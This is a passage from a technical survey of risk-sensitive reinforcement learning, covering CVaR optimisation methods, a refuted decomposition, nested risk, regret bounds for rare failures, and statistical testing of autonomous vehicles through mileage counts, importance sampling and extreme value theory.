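where r is the next reward and s′ is the state that follows. In words, a state is worth as much as its best action, and an action is worth the expected sum of the immediate reward and the value of wherever the agent lands. An agent that knows the values one step before the end can work out those two steps before the end, and so on back to the start. This procedure is *dynamic programming*. When nobody knows the probabilities, learning algorithms approximate it from experience.

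The equation works because the average over all episodes equals the average of the averages that follow each first step. As a result, the best action depends only on the current state, since the rewards already collected add the same amount to every option. This equality also means that a plan that is best at the start is still best halfway through.

An agent can't compute the worst tenth of all episodes from the worst tenth at each state, because the overall worst tenth may include every episode that passes through one state and none that passes through another.

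### Past rewards and broken plans

An agent that penalizes variance or maximizes CVaR may need to remember its past rewards. Suppose the delivery robot has two jobs left. The first customer tips either 0 or 5, with equal odds. For the second job, the robot can choose a regular delivery that pays 4 or a gamble with equal odds of paying 12 or nothing. For CVaR at α = 0.5, its four possible rules compare as follows.

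| After no tip | After a tip of 5 | Returns | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Regular | 4 or 9 (50% each) | 4 |
| Regular | Gamble | 4 (50%), 5 or 17 (25% each) | 4 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0, 5, 12 or 17 (25% each) | 2.5 |
| Gamble | Regular | 9 (50%), 0 or 12 (25% each) | 4.5 |

The best rule gambles after no tip and plays safe after a tip, although the second job is the same in both cases. No rule that ignores the tip scores above 4, even if it randomizes its choices. A table with one best action per state therefore can't represent the best policy.

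Plans can also fail partway through. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example in which an agent at state A can accept a guaranteed loss of 4 or move on. Moving on earns 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state B. At B, the agent can take a guaranteed 0 or a gamble that earns 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 2 with probability 0.1.

Let α = 0.1. When the agent plans from A, the worst tenth of episodes is exactly the tenth that reaches B, so CVaR is the average return there, which is 0.7 with the gamble and 0 without it. The best plan is to move on and to gamble if the agent lands at B. But if the agent reaches B and applies α = 0.1 again, it considers only the worst tenth of the outcomes that are still possible. CVaR is then −2 with the gamble and 0 without it, so the agent abandons its plan, which is known as *time inconsistency*.

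Many deep learning methods predict the distribution of returns for each action and then, in every state, pick the action with the best CVaR at the same α. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) notes that the resulting policy is optimal for neither static nor nested risk.

### A budget in the state

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott's solution from 2011 starts from the threshold formula for CVaR. Both the policy and the threshold b are there to be maximized over, so the order doesn't matter:

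$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R^\pi) = \max_b \Big\{ b - \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \min_\pi E[(b - R^\pi)^+] \Big\}$$

With b fixed, the inner problem is to minimize an ordinary expected value, the expected shortfall below b. Dynamic programming can do that if the state also records how much of b the agent still has to earn. Let W(s, b) be the smallest expected shortfall from state s with b still to earn. Then

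$$W(s, b) = \min_a E[W(s', b - r)],$$

and at the end of the episode W is whatever remains of b, or zero if nothing does. (With discounting, the remaining budget becomes (b − r)/γ and the right-hand side gains a factor γ.) An outer search then finds the best starting b.

In the example with two jobs, the best starting b is 9. After no tip, the robot still needs 9, and its expected shortfall is 5 with the regular job and 4.5 with the gamble. After a tip, it needs only 4, which the regular job pays, so there is no shortfall. The overall expected shortfall is therefore half of 4.5, or 2.25, which gives 9 − 2.25/0.5 = 4.5, as in the table. Gagne and Dayan's agent also follows its original plan if it tracks the budget. It starts with b = 1 and still needs 1 when it reaches B. It takes the gamble there because the expected shortfall is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, compared with 1 for the certain 0.

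The method is exact but takes a lot of computation. The budget b can take any value in a continuous range, so even a task with ten states has infinitely many pairs of state and budget. Programmers have to round b to a grid or give it to a neural network as an extra input.

The outer search is also difficult because the policy changes with b, so the threshold formula may not have the single peak in b that it has for a fixed policy. In the example with two jobs, the expression equals 4 for every b from 4 to 8 and then rises to 4.5. Some methods alternate between finding the best policy for the current b and resetting b to that policy's VaR. If the robot begins by always taking the regular job, such a method sets b to 4, the regular job is still best, and the search stops there. Moghimi and Ku use this alternating approach to handle any weighted average of CVaRs, for which they consider a full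 search over thresholds impractical. They prove that the objective never falls from one round to the next, which does not guarantee that it reaches the maximum.

### A moving risk level

Yinlam Chow, Aviv Tamar and colleagues tried in 2015 to avoid the budget by tracking the risk level instead. They built on the dual form of CVaR, in which an imagined opponent may make any outcome up to 1/α times as likely. Suppose the next state s has probability p_s and the opponent changes this to ζ_s. That uses up a factor of ζ_s/p_s, so the risk level from there on is αζ_s/p_s:

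$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_\zeta \sum_s \zeta_s \, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha \zeta_s / p_s}(R \mid s)$$

In Gagne and Dayan's example, the opponent raises the probability of reaching B from 0.1 to 1. The risk level at B is then 1, so the agent maximizes the mean there and gambles as planned.

This formula evaluates a given policy. To find the best policy, Chow, Tamar and colleagues let the agent choose its best action separately for every combination of state and risk level. The method looked attractive because risk levels lie between 0 and 1, so a grid covers them easily, and a single table seemed to give the best policy for every starting α. At least six later papers used or extended the method, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles.

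Hau and colleagues refuted the claim that a fine enough grid makes the method optimal. Their counterexample has one decision and uses α = 0.5. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, it chooses between a guaranteed 0 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4. In the second, it receives 10.

With the gamble, 20% of episodes return −50, 50% return 10 and 30% return 100. The worst half consists of all the −50s and three-fifths of the 10s, so CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. With the certain 0, the worst half is all zeros, so CVaR is 0. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4.

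To see why, let ζ be the probability that the opponent assigns to the first state. In this example, the risk level in that state also equals ζ. The first three columns of numbers give the value of each action for some choices of ζ, and the last column gives each action's lowest value over all choices of ζ.

| | ζ = 0.4 | ζ = 0.6 | ζ = 1 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −14 | 4 | 40 | −14 |
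| Certain 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two | 6 | 4 | 40 | 4 |

A real agent commits to an action in the first state, and the opponent then picks the worst ζ for that action. The two actions are then worth −14 and 0, so the agent can get at most 0. In the recursion, the agent chooses after it knows ζ. If the opponent picked ζ = 1, the agent would gamble for a mean of 40, so the opponent picks 0.6, where both actions are worth 4. No actual policy can achieve this value. Chow, Tamar and colleagues had assumed that the order of the two moves makes no difference (a *saddle point* property), but in this example it does. A finer grid cannot correct the error, because the recursion gives 4 even when it is solved exactly.

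The decomposition still evaluates a fixed policy correctly, which Hau and colleagues suspect is why the error went unnoticed for so long. They also show that a similar recursion does find the best policy for VaR, because there the search over ζ is a maximization, like the search over policies, so their order can be swapped. The budget method also avoids this flaw. A recursion that Ni and Lai proposed in 2022 for entropic value at risk, a relative of CVaR, can give the wrong value even for a fixed policy. The refutation also applies to the algorithm that Marc Rigter and co-authors published in 2021 for guarding against both chance and ignorance, although their objective still makes sense.

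*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains where the calculation goes wrong. It proves that the value in the table is never below the true CVaR of the agent's policy, so any error is optimistic. The error arises when no consistent set of risk levels describes the policy's true worst case. In the one-decision example, the table assigns the certain 0 to risk levels below 0.6 and the gamble to levels above 0.6. The worst case for the certain 0 puts all the weight on the first state, which makes the risk level there 1. But the table assigns the gamble to level 1, so the calculation never considers the true worst case of the certain 0.

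Godbout and Durand also prove that a single policy indexed by state and current risk level cannot always serve every starting risk level. In their two-step example with three available actions, agents that start with α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with the same current risk level, 0.5. Each agent needs a different action there, but the policy table can store only one. They conclude that practitioners should train a separate policy for each risk level of interest. They describe the budget method as also limited to one level at a time, but this seems too harsh because its inner recursion does not contain α. A complete table of W therefore covers every level, and only the search for b has to be repeated.

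### Nested risk

Another repair is to optimize nested risk instead, with the risk measure ρ reapplied at every step:

$$V(s) = \max_a \rho\big(r + V(s')\big)$$

This is the Bellman equation with ρ in place of the expectation. It needs no budget or changing risk level, and the agent has no reason to abandon its plan midway.

The drawback is that nested CVaR becomes more cautious as the number of steps grows. Suppose the robot has a 10% chance of losing 1 at each of ten independent steps, and α = 0.1. At the last step, the worst tenth of outcomes are all losses, so the CVaR of the loss is 1. One step earlier, the agent adds that 1 to another loss whose CVaR is also 1. Repeating this back to the first step gives a nested CVaR of 10, which is the loss when all ten steps go wrong. That happens once in ten billion episodes. The static CVaR of the total loss is about 2.85, because the worst tenth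 of episodes includes all those with three or more losses, about 7% of the total, and the rest have two.

Gagne and Dayan extend their example to show how this affects decisions. Whatever the agent does at B, it now loses 5 if three successive events, each with a 10% chance, all occur. From A, the probability of this loss is 1 in 10,000, and it hardly changes the static CVaR. But the nested agent values moving on at −5, so it accepts the certain loss of 4 and gives up a 90% chance of earning 2.

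Shapiro and Li (2026) point out in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that no milder one-step measure adds up to static CVaR if it is coherent and depends only on the distribution of outcomes. Among such measures, only the mean and the worst case are both static and nested.

The same paper weakens the case for requiring time consistency. Whether a plan still looks best midway depends on the risk measure the agent uses at that point, and Shapiro and Li show how to construct measures that make a given policy consistent, mainly on the condition that no other policy is uniformly better. Consistency with some measure is therefore easy to satisfy, and designers still have to check whether that measure describes what they care about.

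A small simulation in Gagne and Dayan makes the choice more concrete. An agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and can leave on the right for a reward of 3 or on the left for a loss of 2. Random slips push it down a row, moves to the right slip twice as often, and falling off the bottom costs 15. At α = 0.18, the nested agent quits at once. The agent that applies the same α afresh in every state sets off to the right but turns back after a slip. The static agent keeps heading right even on the bottom row, where an agent that started there with the same α would turn back. (They computed the static policy with the method that Hau and colleagues later refuted, so it may not be exactly optimal.)

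Static CVaR can therefore make an agent take more risks after bad luck, which is why the robot that received no tip gambles. This behavior is correct if the designers care only about the distribution of complete episodes. It is harder to defend to someone who meets the agent halfway through a bad episode, such as a pedestrian near a robot that is already very late. Nested CVaR avoids this problem, but over a long task it can come close to planning for the worst case. The three agents in the grid behave more alike at very low or very high α, so the choice among them matters most at moderate levels of caution.

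Entropic risk avoids much of this dilemma. It isn't coherent, so the result about the mean and the worst case does not apply. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, applying the entropic formula at every step of an undiscounted task gives the same number as applying it once to the total. In the ten-step example with β = −1, both versions give −1.59, compared with a mean of −1.

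Discounting breaks this match. The static objective then requires a risk parameter of βγ^t at step t, so the agent has to become less cautious as time passes. *Beyond Expectation* keeps β fixed and optimizes the nested version instead:

$$U(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r + \tfrac{\gamma}{\beta} \log E\big[e^{\beta U(s')}\big] \Big\}$$

The paper proves that this update is a *contraction*. Applying the update to two different guesses for U shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeating the update converges to it. For a fixed policy, the gap between the nested and static values shrinks roughly in proportion to β as β approaches zero, so a designer who wants only mild caution loses little by using the nested version.

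### Agents that never stop

A power grid controller may run for years without distinct episodes. A static risk measure applies to total reward, so designers can use one here only if they discount future rewards or divide time into arbitrary episodes.

*Ergodic Risk Measures* argues that neither static nor nested risk suits an agent that must keep learning. The paper requires that the agent can compute its risk from a finite memory and that new observations keep influencing that risk. It argues convincingly that static measures fail one requirement or the other, because a measure over an endless future needs infinite memory and one that ends at step N ignores everything after N. Its argument against nested risk is less convincing. It claims that time consistency prevents future observations from changing which outcome the agent considers riskier, but time consistency requires only that an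 outcome preferred in every state the agent might reach tomorrow is also preferred today. The agent may still change its ranking once it learns which state it has reached. A better objection is that nested planning relies on a model of the future that may go out of date.

The paper instead applies the risk measure to the reward of a single time step and averages the result over the long run. In the main experiments, an agent chose between two states with different reward distributions. It moved from one to the other when the researchers made it more risk-averse, and it also adapted when they changed the reward distributions. The task is tiny, so the experiments show only that the idea can work.

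*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar objective, the CVaR of a single period's cost once the system has reached a steady state. The threshold formula again turns this into a problem with a Bellman equation, but the right threshold is the VaR under the current policy, so it changes whenever the policy improves. The algorithm updates the threshold, the table of action values and the policy together, and changes the policy most slowly so that the other two can adjust to it.

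They prove that the estimates of the threshold and the action values track their moving targets. They prove a weaker result for the policy, which converges to a local optimum if, late enough in training, it comes close to one where the best action in every state is strictly better than the others. An earlier algorithm by Juan Sebastian Rojas and Chi-Guhn Lee has been proven to converge to the optimal CVaR, but the proof requires balanced updates across all states and actions, and an agent that gradually stops exploring does not meet this requirement.

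Long-run CVaR also differs from the risk of a total because it ignores how bad periods cluster. A machine that fails for one hour in every 20 and a machine that fails for five whole days in every 100 are both out of order 5% of the time. If each hour of failure is equally harmful, their long-run CVaRs are equal, even though a hospital that depended on such a machine would consider the second one riskier.

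### From tables to neural networks

Nearly all of these guarantees assume a finite number of states and a separate table entry for each. Real agents use neural networks, which generalize from some states to others and make errors in doing so. The negative results still hold for these agents. A network trained on the refuted recursion will at best converge to the same wrong answer, and a more accurate network will only get closer to that answer. The threshold formula also still holds, so a network that receives the budget as an input is trained on the right problem, but it is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy.

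Guarantees for nested entropic risk are partial. *Beyond Expectation* proves that its learned value estimate converges if it is a weighted sum of fixed features and other conditions hold, including strong enough regularization (a penalty on large weights). The proof does not cover neural networks. The estimate also may not converge to the true value, because errors remain from the features, the learned transition model and a simplification of the exponential formula.

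The paper shows that, with this simplification, its method reduces to ordinary risk-neutral learning with a reward that depends on how unpredictable the next state is, even if the learned model is perfect. When β is negative, the adjustment rewards unpredictability, which is the opposite of what a cautious agent needs. The contraction proof is sound, but it applies to an exact recursion that the practical algorithm does not compute.

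Moghimi and Ku directly compare theory and practice for static risk. With a fixed threshold and exact return distributions, they prove that after k passes their policy falls short of the best one by at most γ^(k+1)/α times the largest possible return. A smaller α therefore requires more passes for the same guarantee. At γ = 0.99, reducing α from 1 to 0.1 adds about 230 passes.

They then trained neural networks with the same method. In a simulated trading task, agents trained for CVaR at α = 0.2 reached a CVaR of −0.21, compared with −1.36 for agents trained for the mean. But agents that applied a fixed α in every state, a method with no guarantee, reached −0.17. In a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft in gusty wind, training for CVaR at α = 0.2 gave a CVaR of −13.5, while training for the mean gave −8.1. This difference may be chance, since results varied widely among the five training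 runs, but there is no sign that training for CVaR improved CVaR. A rival method that includes a budget in its state, and is proven to converge to the best policy in the exact case, did poorly in three of its five runs.

Moghimi and Ku attribute such failures partly to the approximations and to randomness in the environment, and partly to CVaR itself, which ignores everything an agent could learn from its successful episodes. When they trained the network on an equal mix of the mean and CVaR at α = 0.2, the worst outcomes improved with little loss in the average.

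## Statistical results on how much data rare failures require

An agent that maximizes CVaR at α = 0.01 learns mainly from the worst 1% of its episodes, so it needs many more episodes than a risk-neutral agent to learn equally well. Testing the finished policy then requires new data, because most of the training episodes came from earlier, worse policies. These tests often need more data than anyone can collect on real streets, and methods that need less data rely on assumptions about failures that nobody has observed.

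### Learning a policy with a good tail

Theorists measure the cost of learning by *regret*, which adds up how far the agent falls short of the best policy while it learns. For CVaR, the regret over K episodes is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ \mathrm{CVaR}^*_\alpha - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R^{\pi_k}) \right],$$

where π_k is the policy that the agent uses in episode k and CVaR* is the highest CVaR that any policy can reach. Returns here lie between 0 and 1, so a regret of 30 after 1,000 episodes means an average shortfall of 0.03.

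Wang and colleagues proved that some regret is unavoidable. For any α below 1/2, every learning algorithm faces some task with S states and A actions in which its expected regret is at least

$$\frac{1}{24e}\sqrt{\frac{S(A-1)K}{\alpha}}$$

once K is large enough. Apart from constants, this grows as √(SAK/α). The corresponding limit for the mean is √(SAK).

The proof uses two options with nearly equal failure probabilities but very different CVaRs. Suppose a robot can cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel, and a trip returns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The bridge fails with probability α and the tunnel with probability α − ε. The worst α fraction of bridge trips are all failures, so the bridge's CVaR is 0. The worst α fraction of tunnel trips includes some successes, which raise the tunnel's CVaR to ε/α.

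If the bridge fails on 1% of trips and the tunnel on 0.5%, their CVaRs at α = 0.01 are 0 and 0.5, although their mean returns differ by only 0.005. After 100 trips by each route, there is a 37% chance of no failures on the bridge and a 61% chance of none in the tunnel, so the robot has learned very little about which route is better. At α = 0.5, failure rates of 50% and 25% give the same two CVaRs, but 100 trips by each route will almost certainly show which is better.

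In general, telling the two routes apart takes a number of trips proportional to α/ε². If Δ = ε/α is the gap in CVaR, that number is 1/(αΔ²). The robot loses little if the gap is very small, and it soon notices a large gap. It loses the most when the gap is about 1/√(αK), which it can only just detect by the end of K episodes. Losing that much in each episode adds up to √(K/α). More states and actions mean more options to try, which brings in the factor SA.

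The unavoidable average regret per episode is proportional to √(SA/(αK)), so moving from the mean to CVaR at α = 0.01 multiplies it by about ten. Returning to the original level takes 100 times as many episodes. These figures apply to the hardest tasks, and an agent that also learns from near misses may need far less data.

Wang and colleagues also designed an algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, that comes close to the limit. It plans with the budget method of Bäuerle and Ott, using transition probabilities estimated from experience. It lowers the estimated shortfall for actions it has rarely tried, which makes it more likely to choose them. Its regret grows at most as √(SAK)/α, leaving aside logarithms and terms that matter less as K increases. At α = 0.01, that is ten times the rate in the lower bound. If returns are continuous and their probability density never falls too low, the bound on the algorithm's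 regret improves to √(SAK/α), which matches the lower bound.

The continuity condition excludes pass-or-fail tasks, which are often the ones that matter for safety. Wang and colleagues needed the condition because their proof relies on estimating the VaR, and when returns take only a few values, that estimate may never become reliable, however much data is collected. For example, a fair coin that pays 0 or 1 has a median of 0 under the definition of VaR used here, but the sample median of any odd number of tosses is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

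*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) removed the condition without changing the algorithm. CVaR-UCBVI picks the threshold b with the highest estimated value of b − (expected shortfall)/α. A threshold of 0 always scores 0, so the chosen threshold scores at least 0, and its estimated shortfall is therefore at most α. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance cannot exceed its mean, so the variance is at most α plus an estimation error that shrinks with experience. The proof needs only this bound on the variance and doesn't have to locate the VaR.

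This answers a question that Wang and colleagues left open, but the better rate applies only to very long training. Other terms in the bound still grow as 1/α and, according to Chen, become negligible only when K is well above both S²A²H⁴/α² and S³AH²/α, where H is the number of steps in an episode. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.01, that means more than 160 billion episodes. The result also assumes a table of states and known reward distributions.

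Low regret is also a weak form of safety. A bound on regret limits the total shortfall over all K episodes, but a single episode can still destroy the robot. Wang and colleagues say that low regret guarantees safe exploration, although their algorithm deliberately tries actions it has little data on.

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes a related difficulty in training neural networks. A network learns by estimating, from a batch of data, how to adjust its weights. Suppose that only a fraction p of the data involves danger and that the rest adds only noise that averages to zero. Liu and Feng prove, under a further independence assumption, that discarding the rest leaves the expected adjustment unchanged and divides its variance by at least 1/p. If one moment in a million is dangerous, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million. The problem gets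 worse as an agent becomes safer, because it produces fewer dangerous moments to learn from. Discarding data requires knowing which moments are dangerous, which Liu and Feng acknowledge is difficult.

### Checking a finished policy

Suppose a finished policy completes n independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

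$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, engineers need about three million runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in a million runs. A fleet of 1,000 robots making ten runs a day each would take 300 days to complete them. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million runs, and two failures raise it to about 6.3 million.

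A robot that only just meets the target will probably fail this test. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has a 5% chance of completing three million runs without a failure. At one in ten million, the chance is 74%. To have a good chance of passing, the robot therefore has to be much safer than the target.

Medicine uses the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a drug trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can overstate the frequency of an unobserved side effect. After 300 patients without a reaction, it gives an upper limit of 1%, even if the drug is harmless. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero means little unless the researchers looked thoroughly. Similarly, a robot that cannot sense when it hits someone's ankle will record no failure.

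The same shortage of data limits estimates of CVaR from tests. Of 100 test episodes, ten fall in the tail at α = 0.1 and only one at α = 0.01. The estimate at α = 0.01 is therefore just the loss in the worst episode. Suppose a policy incurs a loss of 1,000 in 1% of episodes and nothing otherwise. Its true CVaR at α = 0.01 is 1,000, but 37% of 100-episode tests contain no losses and give an estimate of 0. Using α = 0.1 doesn't help much. The true value is then 100, and the estimate is 0, 100, 200 or more, depending on how many losses occurred in the test.

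Choosing among policies makes such tests even less reliable. If a team trains 20 policies that each fail in 1% of episodes and tests each for 100 episodes, about seven will have perfect records. A policy chosen for its perfect record is no safer than the rest.

### Miles of driving

The best-known application of this arithmetic is to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they match or beat the safety record of American drivers in 2013. All the figures in the table use 95% confidence, and those in the last column also give a car that really is 20% safer than human drivers an 80% chance of passing the test.

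| Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to estimate the rate within 20% | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles come from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles needed to show a 20% improvement. (Kalra and Paddock also give a figure of 5 billion miles for this, but a car that is 20% safer would fail that test half the time.) Cars that are 20% safer would be involved in about 99 deaths over the 11 billion miles, so the proof would come far too late to help decide whether to allow them on the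 road.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this study and similar ones by Mobileye and Volvo rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection matters for very safe cars. For a car that is 90% safer than a human driver, the formula behind the 5 billion figure gives only 31 million miles. Human drivers would cause about a third of a death on average over that distance, so driving it without a death would be almost no evidence that the car is safer. The objection hardly matters for a 20% improvement, where the expected number of deaths is large, and it doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the binomial distribution.

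The human benchmark also changes. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and a driverless car that only matches the drivers of 2013 may be less safe than later drivers. Measuring crash and injury rates takes far fewer miles than measuring death rates, and driverless fleets have now driven far more than the 1.3 million miles that Google's test cars had covered by 2015. But a low crash rate is evidence of a low death rate only if the cars' crashes are no more severe than those of human drivers.

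### Software updates and earlier confidence

When a company retrains its driving software, the new policy has driven no miles, and the old policy's failure-free record applies to it only to the extent that the two behave alike. Kalra and Paddock note that as cars improve, verifying each change in performance takes many millions of miles, and companies release updates far more often than they could complete that much driving.

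Knowing exactly which situations an update affects could greatly reduce the test miles needed. If an update affects only driving in snow, which makes up 1% of all miles, the company needs 2.75 million miles in snow without a death to show that snow adds no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of total driving. Ordinary driving would take 275 million miles to include that much snow, but the company could send its cars to a snowy region instead. This works if the update changes only a separate braking module, but retraining a single neural network for snow can also change how the car behaves in sunshine.

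Engineers usually have reasons to trust a system before it drives, such as design reviews and component tests. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, argues that the useful question is how much driving adds to this confidence. Suppose a system fails either once in 10 million runs or once in 100,000. After 100,000 runs without a failure, an engineer who began 90% sure of the lower rate should be 96% sure, while one who began 50% sure should be 73% sure.

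This is more realistic than ignoring everything except mileage, but the answer depends heavily on the starting figure. Strong claims are still hard to prove, according to the post. An update that changes the design can also weaken the reasons for the original confidence, so the engineer has to justify a new starting figure.

### Making rare events common

A simulator can produce dangerous situations much more often than a street does. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each simulated crash less weight:

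$$P(\text{crash}) = E_q\!\left[ \mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}(x) \, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \right]$$

Here x is everything that happens in a test, p(x) is its natural probability, q(x) is its probability in the modified simulator, and the indicator **1** equals 1 if there is a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a child runs out on one trip in 100,000 and the robot hits the child in 10% of these cases, so the true crash rate is one in a million. Engineers make the child run out on half of all simulated trips and correct for this by giving each crash a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. A thousand runs produce about 50 crashes, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.00002/1,000, or one in a million. Under natural conditions, a thousand runs would almost certainly contain no crashes.

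In real traffic it is much harder to know which events to make common. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to find them in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). The network controls when a simulated car near the test vehicle does something dangerous, such as cutting in, and its reward rises with the precision of the resulting crash estimate. Like Liu and Feng, the team trained it only on critical moments. In a related task, where a network learned to cause as many crashes as possible, this filter removed 99.3% of the time steps, and an ordinary algorithm that kept them all made no progress.

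The test vehicle crashed about once in six million 400-metre runs in ordinary simulated traffic and about once in 300 in the hostile traffic. After weighting, the two methods agreed on the crash rate, but reaching the same precision took 190 million runs in ordinary traffic, compared with an average of 91,000 in hostile traffic. The same hostile traffic, without retraining, also sped up the testing of a second driving model about a thousandfold. The team then drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. Across all of their experiments, they report speeding up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

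In one variant of the method, the network collected its training data with the policy it was currently learning. It caused more and more crashes, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. A method that concentrates on a few kinds of crash can miss others entirely, and because its results vary little, the estimate then looks precise. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting the data with a fixed policy. Liu and Feng add that in complex scenes the weights can vary so much that importance sampling becomes very inefficient.

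Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the result of ordinary simulation, but it may still differ from the rate on real roads. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the example of a roundabout where the simulator understates the crash rate because the distances between simulated cars differ from those between real ones. If children run out ten times as often as the simulator assumes, the accelerated estimate is ten times too low, and more runs make it more precise without correcting the error. A danger missing from the simulator contributes nothing to the estimate, just as it contributes nothing to CVaR. Importance sampling therefore assumes that every serious failure can happen in the simulator, with roughly the right probability.

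### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme value theory estimates the far tail of a distribution from less extreme outcomes. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The method starts with a high threshold u and looks at the *exceedances*, the amounts by which losses above u exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, the exceedances over a high enough threshold approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

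$$P(X - u > y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale σ describes the typical size of the exceedances, and the shape ξ describes how slowly large ones become rarer. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes an ordinary exponential decay, and at ξ = 1 or more the average loss in the tail is infinite. Once engineers have fitted σ and ξ, the CVaR of the loss is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1 + \frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right], \qquad s = \frac{P(X>u)}{\alpha}.$$

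Suppose that 500 of 10,000 test episodes have a loss above 50, and the fit gives σ = 10 and ξ = 0.2. For α = 0.001, s is 0.05/0.001 = 50 and the estimated CVaR is about 137. The fit uses all 500 of these episodes, while averaging the worst episodes directly would use only ten. But the estimate depends strongly on the shape parameter ξ. With the same σ, the estimated CVaR would be 114 if ξ were 0.1 and 171 if ξ were 0.3, and 500 exceedances are too few to reliably rule out an error of 0.1 in ξ.

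*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses this estimate to train neural networks. An earlier version of the method had to re-evaluate the objective for every parameter of the policy, which is impractical for a network with thousands of parameters. The new version computes the adjustments to all parameters at once. At each training step, it uses a series of statistical tests to pick a threshold between the 80th and 99th percentiles of the losses. If no threshold passes, it falls back to averaging the worst outcomes directly.

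Pérez Mendoza and Godin's main experiment is a simulated hedging problem. A firm has sold an option that pays the buyer the amount by which a share price exceeds 140 after 63 trading days. The price starts at 100, so the firm usually pays nothing, but rare upward jumps can be expensive. Each day, a network sets how many shares the firm holds as protection. They trained one network with the extreme value estimate and another with the direct average, both at α = 0.001, and recorded the loss remaining at the end.

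| Remaining loss | Direct average | Extreme value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 100,000 ordinary scenarios | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 95th percentile, ordinary | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Mean, 3,000 extreme scenarios | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile, extreme | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Maximum, extreme | 114.27 | 84.36 |

In the extreme scenarios, where the payout to the buyer is among the highest 0.1%, the new method reduced the mean loss by about 43% without making ordinary results worse. The advantage persisted across training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 simulated price paths, although more paths didn't clearly improve either method.

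Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that an improvement in selected scenarios doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk. When they compared the two methods over four training runs, the new one lowered CVaR faster at first, but the two were level after about 20 of the 50 training rounds. The published losses are also hard to reconcile. About 100 of the 100,000 ordinary scenarios should meet the same definition of extreme, and the direct-average network should lose more than 49.22 in about five of these. But the largest loss reported for that network is 50.09 in the ordinary scenarios and 114.27 in the extreme ones, a difference that chance could produce but rarely would.

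Pérez Mendoza and Godin prove that their CVaR estimate converges to the true value if the tail above the threshold follows the generalized Pareto distribution exactly, but passing a statistical test doesn't establish that it does. The fitting procedure also keeps ξ below 1/2, so it will understate the risk if the real tail is heavier.

Even with a good fit, extreme value theory assumes that the worst failures are larger versions of those already recorded. This is plausible for a share price, and perhaps for a robot that sometimes stops too close to pedestrians, since a collision is in a sense a stop that came slightly too late. But the theory cannot predict a failure with a different cause, such as a map error that sends the robot down a flight of stairs, because the distances the robot kept from pedestrians on previous trips contain no information about that risk.

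## Simulation experiments on training agents for the tail

The most direct way to train a neural network for CVaR is to run a batch of episodes, keep the worst ones and make the policy less likely to repeat what it did in them. Aviv Tamar, Yonatan Glassner and Shie Mannor published this method, *CVaR policy gradient*, in 2015, and researchers still use it as the baseline for new methods. In some simulated mazes, it fails to find a safe path that is obvious to a person, even with larger batches of episodes.

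### Learning from the worst episodes

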